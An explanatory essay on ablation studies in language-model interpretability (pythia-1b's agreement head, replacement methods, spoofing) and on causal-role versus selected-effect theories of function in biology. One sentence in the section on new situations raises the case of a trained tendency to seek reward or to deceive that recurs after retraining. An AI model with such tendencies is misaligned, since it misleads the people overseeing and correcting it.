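# Causal-role and selected-effect functions in ablation studies of trained networks

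## Ablation, and two meanings of function

In an ablation study of a neural network, researchers disable one part and measure how the network's behaviour changes. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region gives evidence of what that region contributes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call ablation the simplest kind of intervention on neural networks, artificial or biological. Researchers often describe the result in terms of purpose. If disabling a part makes a language model start making grammatical mistakes, they conclude that the part is "for" grammar.

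The claim that a part is "for" something is ambiguous, and philosophers of biology have long argued over the same ambiguity in talk about organs. A part's causal-role function is what it now contributes to its system, while its selected-effect function is the past effect that explains, through some process of selection, why the part is there. Ablations clearly provide evidence about causal-role function. Whether they also provide evidence about selected-effect function is harder to settle and depends partly on how a network comes to have its parts.

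### How training sets the weights

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations vary with the input, while weights change only during training.

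A language model's weights start out random. The model then trains to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, assigning a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If "The keys to the cabinet" is followed by "are", a model that gave "are" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39 on that token. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be about 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero.

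Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The computer runs the model on a batch of text and works out the average loss. It then calculates a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The factor η, the learning rate, keeps the steps small. With a slope of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.002. Then the computer takes a fresh batch and repeats. Real training programs use refined versions of this rule, but the principle is the same. Pythia-1b, the main example below, is an open language model with roughly a billion weights that was trained for 143,000 such steps.

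The rule contains nothing specific to grammar, and nobody decides in advance which neurons will handle it. Each slope depends on the current values of all the other weights, so the same small change to a weight can help at one point in training and hurt at another.

A checkpoint is a copy of all of a network's weights saved during training, and the finished model is the network with the weights it has when training stops. Most work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, covers only finished models, partly because checkpoints are hard to get. Naomi Saphra, who studies training, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that even companies that open up their models' internals rarely release checkpoints.

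### Components, attention heads and circuits

A component is any part of a network that researchers can ablate, such as a neuron, a layer, or a direction in activation space. Each dimension of activation space is the activation of one neuron, so a direction is a weighted combination of activations. Researchers can remove that combination while leaving the rest alone. Directions matter because networks often spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts. Millière and Buckner note that this makes it hard to infer a single neuron's role from the damage caused by ablating it.

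Attention heads are the components that matter most in what follows. They belong to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer adds something to those lists. Much of this work happens at one token at a time. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. In a model that predicts the next token, a head at a given position scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum:

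output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is a list of numbers that the head derives from one position, and each a is the proportion of its weight that the head gives to that position. A head that gives nearly all its weight to "keys" can bring information about "keys" to the place where the model predicts "is" or "are". Pythia-1b has 16 layers of eight heads each, 128 in all. A label such as L13 H7 gives a head's layer and its number within that layer.

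A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe one for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. A single attention head, L13 H7, carries number information to the end of the phrase, where eight more neurons influence the choice of verb, some of them working against the correct form. The researchers do not regard these 18 neurons and one head as the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal.

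### How an ablation works

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a component and a set of inputs that exercise the ability of interest.
2. Choose a replacement for the component's output, one that holds no information about the particular input.
3. Run the model on the inputs twice, once intact and once with the replacement in place.
4. Compare the scores.

The weights stay as training left them; in this procedure the experimenter overrides only an activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the result as a difference:

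Δ = P(model with the component ablated) − P(intact model)

P is the chosen measure of performance. If P is a loss, a large positive Δ means the ablation did a lot of damage. Researchers can repeat this for each component in turn. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues did so in 2019 for all 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most made little difference.

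The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input picked at random. All three delete the information the component would have supplied. They can also cause what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement value carries false information or clashes with the rest of the network's activity in a way that never occurred in training. To reduce this harm, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that damages performance least. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with a task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, their method caused 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. Much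 of the damage measured by the older methods on this task therefore came from the inserted value, and at most the remainder came from losing the component's information.

Later components also sometimes compensate for a removed head by restoring part of its effect, and the amount restored varies from input to input. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use this finding to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that a component matters to some behaviour without showing which operation the component performs. They draw a parallel with zebra finches, whose song recovers after permanent damage to one song region. Suddenly silencing the same region disrupts singing at once because it also upsets circuits downstream. Even determining what a part currently does can therefore take several experiments.

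### Pumping and thumping

The heart is the standard illustration of the ambiguity. It pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and left offspring with hearts of the same kind, and the sound came along with the pumping. Garson notes in *Function and Teleology* that if a doctor hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and saves the patient's life, the sound helps to explain why that one heart is still there, but not why people have hearts in the first place.

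Stopping a heart is a crude ablation. Circulation fails, which shows that the heart was driving it. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1616 passage in which William Harvey names pumping blood as the heart's chief function. Harvey could do this more than two centuries before Darwin explained how natural selection could produce such an organ. What the heart does and what it was selected for happen to be the same, which is probably why the two questions are so easy to confuse.

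What a thing does and why it is there can be different. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagines a block of stone that fell from a ruined ancient building and stuck upright in a zodiac mosaic. The local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. They would miss the stone if someone removed it, but telling the time is not why it is there. Cummins drew the stronger conclusion that, except in artefacts, a thing's function never explains its presence, because what this heart does now cannot have caused this heart to exist. Defenders of selected-effect functions reply that the pumping of earlier hearts did cause it to exist.

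### The same two questions about an attention head

Yao and colleagues tested pythia-1b on pairs of phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Their score, the agreement gap, is the average log ratio of the correct verb's probability to the incorrect verb's. In the finished model the gap was +3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one. When they replaced the output of head L13 H7 with its average, the gap fell to +1.15, a ratio of about three to one.

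A further test reduces the worry about spoofing, which arises with any mean ablation. The researchers found a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that seemed to carry grammatical number. Averaging out that direction alone reduced the gap to +1.01. Averaging out the other 255 dimensions left it at +3.64, slightly higher than in the intact model. The damage therefore comes from losing one specific signal, and there is good reason to think this head carries the subject's number to the verb in the finished model.

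The checkpoints make it less plausible that training produced such a head because the model needed one to get its verbs right and so lower its loss. By step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, pythia-1b already chose the right verb for both members of 99 per cent of the pairs. At that stage two other heads, L15 H7 and L15 H2, did almost all of the carrying. L13 H7 became the most important head only by step 18,000, and accuracy at the end of training was if anything a little lower, at 94.8 per cent. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for a sparser one, but they leave the cause of the switch to future work. The later head may have lowered the loss on agreement in ways that the test sentences do not measure, or it may have first formed because it was useful for something else.

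The vocabulary of interpretability does little to separate the two questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets researchers the task of describing a component's "functional role", meaning what causes the component to activate, what happens after it does, or preferably both. Those are facts about a network in operation. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra distinguishes working out how a model works, where most of the field puts its effort, from working out why it works that way. One way to study the why is to watch a structure and an ability arise during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that in one family of models, attention to syntactic relations appears just before grammatical skill does. This approach requires training checkpoints, which nobody outside the developer has for many models.

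The central question is whether any ablation of a finished model, however careful, can show what a component was selected for. This is not obviously impossible. Researchers can inspect a network in a way they cannot inspect Cummins's stone, since they can examine every weight and often know which loss the training procedure was lowering.

Knowing what L13 H7 does now is enough to predict that disabling it will harm agreement in this model, on sentences like the ones tested. Whether retraining would produce a similar head depends on why this one arose. If it arose because it improved agreement, a new run on a language whose verbs never change with number should not produce one like it. If it arose because it carried other information about the subject, and number was included incidentally, the new run may well produce a similar head anyway.

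The same difficulty arises in new situations, because a part's history includes the range of cases that shaped it. Yao and colleagues found a circuit that carried over to relative clauses and to sentences from Wikipedia but failed on their own templates when they added an adverb to the end. Someone who knew which sentences had shaped the circuit might have predicted that failure. This matters more when the trait is a tendency to seek reward or to deceive, because a developer who is wrong about what training favoured may retrain the model and get the same tendency again.

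## Causal-role function: what a part contributes now

Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function helps to explain how the larger system does something. Most philosophers who wrote about functions at the time assumed that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. Ernest Nagel, for example, took "the function of chlorophyll is to enable photosynthesis" to mean that green plants cannot photosynthesise without chlorophyll. If a green plant photosynthesises, one can then deduce that it contains chlorophyll. Cummins replied that this deduction does not explain how the chlorophyll came to be there, just as deducing a building's height from the length of its shadow does not explain why the building is that tall.

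### Cummins's definition

The explanation starts from a capacity, which is something a system will do under the right conditions. The researcher breaks that capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts and describes how the parts must be organised to produce the complex one. Cummins's example is an assembly line. The line can turn out a finished product because each worker or machine can carry out one task, and the tasks happen in a set order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one that helps explain how the line makes its product.

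In general form, a part x has the function of doing φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do ψ, if and only if two conditions hold:

1. x can do φ in s.
2. A gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of how s can do ψ, and x's capacity to do φ is part of that explanation.

For the heart, φ is pumping, s is the circulatory system and ψ is carrying oxygen, food and waste around the body.

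The word "appropriate" is meant to address trivial analyses. Cummins considered one in which every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a characteristic bodily noise, and the heart supplies the throb. This is true, but few people would conclude that the heart's function is to throb audibly. He answered that an analysis is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' capacities are than the capacity under study, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the organisation of the parts contributes. Analysing a noise into smaller noises meets all three criteria poorly. Cummins accepted that this makes function a matter of degree, and that some philosophers would find that disappointing.

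### What follows from the definition

A part has a function only relative to some capacity of the whole. If an assembly line makes several products, a worker's task may be his function with respect to one product and irrelevant to another. Similarly, what an attention head is for depends on which of the model's abilities we want to explain.

The definition also does not mention history. Cummins's example was the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species also have one, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. He thought the vacuole was almost certainly present for the same reason in both groups, in which case that reason could not be that it expels water. The reply *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees that the main purpose of functional analysis is to explain present capacities, but objects that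 Cummins went too far in making causal history irrelevant to function. The definition does not depend on that stronger claim. If an engineer typed in the weights of pythia-1b by hand, every component would have the same causal-role functions as in the trained model.

The account also has trouble with accidents and malfunctions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's control of the flow, so it seems to have a function. Cummins can answer that the analysis is too simple to be of interest, but critics find that test vague. Malformed hearts raise the opposite problem. A heart that cannot pump fails the first condition, so on this account pumping is not its function, whereas a doctor would say that pumping is what it is failing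 to do. Cummins accepted this result. According to the encyclopedia, others have argued that anatomists can identify a malformed heart by its structure and ancestry, without referring to its function.

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb to their test phrases. On Cummins's account, the circuit lacks the capacity to handle those phrases, and there is no further fact about what it was supposed to do. Calling the failure a malfunction requires a standard from outside that account, such as the developer's intentions or the circuit's history.

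### Circuits as functional analyses

Interpretability research on circuits follows Cummins's pattern closely. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes this work as decomposition and localisation, two steps familiar from biology. Researchers divide an ability into simpler operations, then look for the components that carry them out. The agreement circuit fits this pattern, with separate components for detecting a plural subject, carrying the signal and adjusting the verbs' probabilities. The analysis also does well on Cummins's test of interest, because carrying a signal is much simpler than getting grammar right and the order of the steps matters.

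The parallel extends to claims about what networks represent. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, proposes that brain activity represents something by having the function, in Cummins's sense, of tracking it. On this view, a claim that a head's output represents grammatical number would also be a claim about the output's present role.

If functions depend on the capacity under study, there may be no single correct way to divide up a network, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They discuss sparse autoencoders, tools that redescribe a network's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the settings, the tool finds a few broad features or many narrow ones, and researchers have often treated this disagreement as a sign that they have yet to find the true set. Williams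 and colleagues suggest judging each division by how well it supports prediction and control for a given purpose. Once a researcher has chosen a capacity and proposed an analysis of it, experiments can still show that the analysis is wrong.

Ablation is the usual experiment, but it does not test the definition directly. It measures whether the system can do without a part, while under the definition a part's function depends on whether it figures in the explanation of how the system actually does the job. Cummins pointed out, against Nagel, that his own left kidney had the function of removing waste from his blood, even though his right kidney could have managed alone if the left were removed. Ablation can miss a part's function wherever another part can take over, and trained networks do contain redundant heads.

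The obvious remedy is to remove components together. Pythia-1b has 128 heads, which make 8,128 pairs and 341,376 sets of three. Testing every pair is feasible, but the number of larger sets soon becomes unmanageable, so researchers need some prior idea of which components might compensate for one another's removal.

### How the replacement value changes the answer

A small invented example shows how much the choice of replacement can matter.

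Suppose a component outputs 5 when the subject is singular and 7 when it is plural. Later layers set the log odds of a plural verb at 3 × (output − 6). The intact model then gives the correct verb a probability of about 0.95, a loss of 0.05. If half the test phrases are singular and half plural, the usual replacements give these results:

| Replacement | Loss on singular phrases | Loss on plural phrases | Average rise in loss |
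|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Zero | 0.00 | 18.00 | 8.95 |
| Output on a random phrase (resample) | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Average output, 6 (mean) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Every replacement removes the same information, but zero does the most damage because it is far outside the range of the component's outputs, and the later layers process it as an extreme case of a singular subject. Resampling inserts realistic values, but half of them are wrong, and in those cases the model assigns high probability to the wrong verb. The mean leaves the model with roughly equal probabilities for the two verbs. In this example, the mean is also the best constant, the one that optimal ablation would find. In a real network, the mean and the optimal constant usually differ because later layers combine many values at once and respond to them nonlinearly.

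Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage than the best constant. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. The best constant also holds no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from the other methods counts as spoofing.

The choice of ablation method can also change which components look important. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2-small's components by importance under several methods and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, a more careful method that takes the replacement from a closely matched input. For a sentence about Mary and John, the matched input is the same sentence with other names. The correlation with the counterfactual ranking was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and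 resample ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation. A researcher who relied on zero ablation could therefore easily pick the wrong components for further study. Counterfactual ablation has its own limits, since someone has to devise a suitable match for every task, and the matched input may contain some of the information that the ablation was meant to remove.

### How the inputs and the measure change the answer

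Suppose all the test phrases in the invented example had plural subjects. The component would output 7 on every phrase, so its average output would also be 7 and mean ablation would have no effect. Optimal ablation would show no effect either. A component that carries information appears idle on any set of inputs where that information never varies.

Geneticists have met this problem on a large scale with baker's yeast, whose genes they can delete one at a time. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* describes the deletion of 2,026 likely genes, more than a third of the total. Only 17 per cent were essential in rich medium, a broth that supplies most of what a yeast cell needs. But closer measurement of more than 500 strains showed that 40 per cent grew less well in either rich medium or a simpler one.

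Deleting any one of about 80 per cent of yeast genes has no obvious effect in rich medium. Geneticists therefore ran 1,144 assays in which they exposed the deletion strains to various chemicals and environmental stresses. In at least one of these, 97 per cent of the deletions had a measurable effect on growth, so nearly every gene contributed something under some condition.

The finding that most of BERT's heads make little difference may depend on the test conditions, as the yeast results in rich medium did. Repeating the yeast work on a network would require allowing for chance, since with a thousand tests per component, a few will show an effect by chance alone. A positive result also would not show that the component was selected for that effect. If losing a gene makes yeast vulnerable to a modern drug, protection against that drug is still not why the gene spread through wild yeast.

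The result also depends on how performance is measured. Averaging out head L13 H7 cut the typical odds in favour of the correct verb about tenfold, but left them above even. A test that checks only whether the correct verb is more probable would show no damage to a phrase with those odds.

Researchers must also choose a standard for judging the ablated model's predictions. The usual standard is the correct answer, but Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions. Some neurons in the agreement circuit lower the probability of the correct verb. Removing such a neuron could improve the score against correct answers, which would make the neuron look like a hindrance. The same neuron would look like a contributor under Li and Janson's standard, which counts any change in the predictions as damage. Cummins's definition allows both conclusions, because the first is about the model's capacity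 to get verbs right and the second is about its tendency to produce the probabilities it does.

### Many functions, one result

An experiment may fit several accounts of what a part does, even with a sound replacement, varied inputs and a sensible measure. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, examines this problem in neuroscience, where researchers can switch chosen groups of cells on or off with light. Her main example is the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in memory.

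In one set of experiments, researchers tagged the dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice explored a new place. They later reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the results. The cells might store the whole memory, store part of it, or hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex. They might also keep similar memories apart, complete a memory from a fragment, or modulate other structures that do these things. Storing the memory and indexing it are incompatible functions. The researchers favoured storage largely because earlier work had located memories in that region.

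Whether a part appears to have a role can depend on the test. Bernier and colleagues inhibited the dentate gyrus in mice and found that the mice needed it to learn to fear a place. Inhibiting it later, when the mice returned to that place, did not stop them from remembering, which suggested that it had no role in retrieval. The researchers then let some mice explore a similar but harmless place beforehand. With the dentate gyrus inhibited, these mice froze less than normal in the dangerous place, while mice without that experience froze more than normal in the harmless one. Both groups seemed to be confusing the two places, so the dentate gyrus did have a role in retrieval, which was to tell similar places apart, something the original test had not required.

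Mace traces the difficulty to two causes. Neuroscientists cannot hold the rest of a circuit fixed while they alter one part, and they have to get their list of candidate functions from outside the experiment. Artificial networks largely remove the first problem, because a researcher can freeze every other activation, but they don't solve the second. The test phrases for L13 H7 vary the subject between singular and plural, so the results fit a head that carries grammatical number, but they might also fit one that carries the idea of several things. Nouns like "scissors", which take a plural verb even when they refer to one object, would help to tell these apart. Mace recommends designing tests like this to separate particular candidates, rather than repeating a standard test.

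### Averages and single cases

Ablation studies usually report an average over many inputs, but people often want to know about a single input, such as whether the model got a particular verb right because of a particular head. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an ablation does not settle such questions. They use a ranking of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, such as the fact that a head is active when the subject is plural. The next covers interventions, such as what happens when someone changes the head's output. The highest covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one actual case if something had been different. Evidence from the lower levels does not establish a counterfactual claim.

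An average can mislead about individual cases. If an ablation lowers the score by 3 on half the inputs and raises it by 1 on the other half, the average is a drop of 1. The component looks helpful overall, although the model does better without it on half the inputs.

Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. A typical example is calling a set of components "the circuit" for a behaviour when the experiment shows only that changing them changes the behaviour. Other routes through the network might produce it too. They describe their work as a pilot study and see the problem as more with the field's vocabulary than with its findings.

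Joshi and colleagues' argument about counterfactuals seems weaker for networks than for people. In Pearl's scheme, answering a counterfactual takes three steps: working out the hidden circumstances of the actual case, making the change, and calculating the result with those circumstances held fixed. A doctor cannot go back and treat the same patient without a drug to see whether the patient would still have recovered. A network with fixed weights has few such hidden circumstances. The same input ordinarily produces the same activations, so a researcher can rerun the prompt with only the head's output changed and see what the model does. One of the open questions Joshi and colleagues list is when such an experiment gives the counterfactual answer in a transformer.

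Rerunning the prompt cannot settle what "without the head" means. In the invented example, for one phrase with a singular subject, replacing the head's output with zero leaves the model still choosing the singular verb, even more confidently than before. Replacing it with the mean makes the two verbs equally probable. Whether the model needed the head to get that phrase right depends on which replacement counts as the head's absence, and the network does not determine that.

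## Selected-effect function: what a part is there for

Cummins's definition leaves out why a part exists. Two years earlier, in 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright had built a definition on exactly that. He proposed that the function of X is Z if two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits much of the definition's success to Wright's insistence on separating functions from lucky benefits. The dirt that works as a valve is an awkward case for Cummins but an easy one for Wright, because controlling the flow is not why the dirt is there.

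Wright's definition still counts too many effects as functions. Godfrey-Smith describes a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The current would wash the small rock away if it were not holding up the large one, so the small rock is there because it holds up the large one. Both of Wright's conditions are met, but few people would say that the small rock is for holding up the large one.

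### Adding a history of selection

In 1984 Ruth Millikan proposed a definition that excludes the rock, because its basic form applies only to things with ancestors. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a simplified version. Applied to a heart, it has three parts:

1. The heart is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier hearts.
2. Those hearts pumped blood, partly because of the features that later hearts copied.
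3. Today's heart exists partly because they pumped blood.

The definition needs a further clause for tools, since a new kind of can opener may resemble no earlier one and may not work. Millikan says such tools have derived functions, which come from whatever produced them. The can opener's function comes from its designer's intentions, and Millikan argues that intentions have functions of their own.

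Hearts are copied indirectly, through genes. Karen Neander's 1991 definition of function, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), makes this explicit. On her definition, an organ's function is what organs of its type did to increase the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, which caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring or through relatives.

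Godfrey-Smith presents Millikan's definition as a refinement of Wright's, but Millikan denies that the two overlap. Wright did not mean "X is there because it does Z" as shorthand for a claim about what earlier Xs did. Millikan objects, as Cummins did, that Wright never explains how a part's present effect could account for its presence. Appealing to the effects of earlier Xs answers this objection.

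### Why the part exists, and how it can fail

Garson uses zebra stripes to show how an effect can help explain why a trait exists. The leading theory is that stripes deter biting flies. If so, today's zebras have stripes because stripes kept flies off their ancestors, who left more offspring than plain zebras and passed the stripes on. The effect comes before the trait it explains, because the two belong to different generations of zebras.

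Some invented numbers show how much a small effect can explain. Suppose 1 per cent of a population is striped, offspring take after their parents, and striped animals leave 5 per cent more offspring because fewer flies bite them. The odds that an animal is striped then grow by 5 per cent each generation:

odds after t generations = starting odds × 1.05ᵗ

Striped animals start as 1 per cent of the population. They make up about 57 per cent after 100 generations and more than 99 per cent after 200. If the flies had ignored the stripes, the share would have stayed near 1 per cent, apart from chance. Deterring flies is therefore part of the reason why nearly every animal is striped, though something else, such as a mutation, had to produce the first striped animal.

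The theory also allows a part to fail at its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did rather than on what it can do now. Millikan regards this as the theory's main advantage over definitions like Cummins's. Success can even be rare. In *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi repeat her example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although at most one in 300 million does so.

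Godfrey-Smith thinks that Cummins's approach can also handle malfunction, by comparing a part with others of its type. A heart malfunctions if it cannot do what other hearts do to keep blood circulating. This works well for hearts because there are billions of them, but it is less clear what to compare head L13 H7 with, since pythia-1b has only one. On a selected-effect theory, the agreement circuit's failure with adverbs is a malfunction only if success on phrases with adverbs is part of why the circuit exists.

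### Selection for and selection of

Suppose the gene for stripes in the invented population also produces dark hooves. Dark hooves then spread from 1 per cent to 99 per cent at the same rate as stripes. Someone who knew only how common each trait was in each generation could not tell which trait had caused the spread.

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the relevant distinction in 1984 using his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls of several sizes and colours. The cylinder also contains a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When the child shakes the toy, each ball falls until it reaches a disc whose holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. *From Toys to Games* uses the same toy to discuss traits that spread together.

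In Sober's example, shaking a toy sorts balls by size, and the smallest balls, which are also the green ones, reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, but the selection is for small size. "Selection of" covers every property of the balls that reach the bottom, while "selection for" covers only the property that got them there.

Changing one property at a time and shaking the toy again shows which property matters. A small ball painted red still falls to the bottom, and a large ball painted green stays near the top. Looking at the holes would also show this, but looking at the balls at the bottom would not, because all of them are both small and green.

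A part's selected-effect function must be an effect the part was selected for. Genes that sit close together on a chromosome often pass to offspring together, so a useless gene can spread because its neighbour is useful. In a comment on a later article in the same debate, Fabian Hundertmark accepts that selection has favoured such a gene, but says it would have no function under the theory because none of its own effects explains its spread.

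### Vestiges, by-products and co-option

What a part does now and what selection favoured it for can differ in several ways, and biologists have names for the most common.

A vestige is a part that selection once favoured for an effect that the part no longer has or that no longer matters. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) give the human appendix as an example in *Sex and Death*. On their account, it housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls. People no longer need to digest it.

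A by-product is a feature that arose as a side effect of something else. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such features spandrels in 1979, after the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome set on rounded arches creates these spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

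Godfrey-Smith gives the example of fruit flies, which, like many invertebrates, develop faster in warmth and become smaller adults. Flies need to be larger where it is dry, because small bodies lose moisture faster. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool ones dry, so the flies grow large where size helps. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same metabolic chemistry makes the flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting size to humidity is not a function of this chemistry, even in the Middle Eastern population, because a fly's metabolism would work this way in any case.

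If an experimenter blocked the effect of temperature on size in the Middle Eastern flies, more of them might well dry out. This would show that the response helps the flies, but it would be a mistake to infer that selection favoured it for that reason.

Co-option is the use of a part for something other than what it was first selected for. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for this in 1982. They suggested, for example, that feathers first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly.

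Co-option can lead to a new selected-effect function. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, describe an early stage in the evolution of the eye, when a patch of light-sensitive cells became folded. The fold made the patch sensitive to the direction of light, which was at first only a useful side effect. Once selection had favoured folded patches for detecting direction, that became their function.

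### How far back to look

Selection favoured feathers first for warmth and then for flight, so a theory of functions has to specify which selection counts. If all of it counted, flying would still be a function of an emu's wings, because selection favoured the wings of its distant ancestors for flight. This would have the strange result that every emu's wings are malfunctioning.

Godfrey-Smith's solution, developed in a 1994 paper, is to count only recent selection. On this modern-history version, a part's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. Selection can maintain a trait long after it has spread to every member of a species. For example, mutations that weaken the wings keep arising in flying birds, and birds that carry them tend to leave fewer offspring. In the emu's lineage, weaker flight stopped reducing the number of offspring, so flight no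 longer explains why emus have wings.

The choice of period changes the verdict on several familiar cases:

| Trait | Function if all past selection counts | Function if only recent selection counts |
|---|---|---|
| Emu's wings | Flight | None, unless the wings have acquired a new use |
| Penguin's flippers | Flight and swimming | Swimming |
| Human appendix, on Sterelny and Griffiths's account | Housing bacteria that digest cellulose | None |
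| Middle Eastern fruit fly's change of size with temperature | None | None |

Vestiges therefore lose their functions on the modern-history version, and by-products never had any. This partly answers García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), who object in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that selected-effect theories could give functions to ostriches' wings and to the useless eyes of some cavefish.

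"Recent" still needs a definition. García-Valdecasas and Deacon report that the philosopher Paul Griffiths proposed a period long enough that a trait would have begun to regress if it had contributed nothing to fitness. Selection also requires variation, so if no mutation has affected a useful trait for a long time, there may have been no recent selection for it. Under the modern-history version, the trait then seems to lose its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a repair by Peter Schwartz, under which a trait keeps its function through such a gap as long as it remains useful. This makes the theory less purely historical, since a trait's function now depends partly on its present usefulness.

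Buller prefers a weaker theory, which avoids the problem differently. It allows an inherited trait to have a function because the trait helped ancestors survive and reproduce, even if no competing variant ever lost out to it. Whether selection requires competing variants also matters for neural networks, since a training run normally has only one current set of weights.

### A body with no history

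Selected-effect theories notoriously imply that a part formed purely by chance has no function. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did and has the same causal-role functions. But it has no ancestors or designer, so on a selected-effect theory pumping is not its function.

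Millikan discusses a similar accidental double and accepts this result. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold to competent speakers but is not. She also denies that any part of the double could be defective, since nothing sets a standard for it. Many people find this hard to believe, especially if they imagine the double having a heart attack.

Millikan's defence is that her definition of function is like "Water is H₂O", which describes what water turned out to be. Intuitions about imaginary doubles are therefore weak evidence against it. She can also explain how Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water before they knew what it was made of. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* also defends the theory, but it maintains that conceptual analysis has an important role in the philosophy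 of science. She therefore has to answer examples like Harvey's by appeal to what biologists mean by "function".

Millikan also argues that accidental doubles do not occur in practice. Nothing as intricate as a working body has ever arisen without a history of selection, she says, so a thing's present abilities are excellent evidence that it has functions. She also claims that, in the actual world, anything with an interesting function in Cummins's sense has a corresponding selected-effect function. Co-option makes this doubtful, because the first feathers that helped an animal glide were doing something interesting that selection had not yet favoured them for. Networks with the same weights but different training histories would raise a problem similar to that of accidental doubles, without requiring a freak accident.

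### Functions as contributions to present goals

New traits raise a more realistic version of the Swampman problem. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, consider a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. The bacterium benefits immediately, but on a selected-effect theory the trait has no function until selection has favoured it, which they find implausible. They also think causal-role accounts count too many effects as functions, since neurons produce heat as well as electrical signals and only producing the signals seems to be a function.

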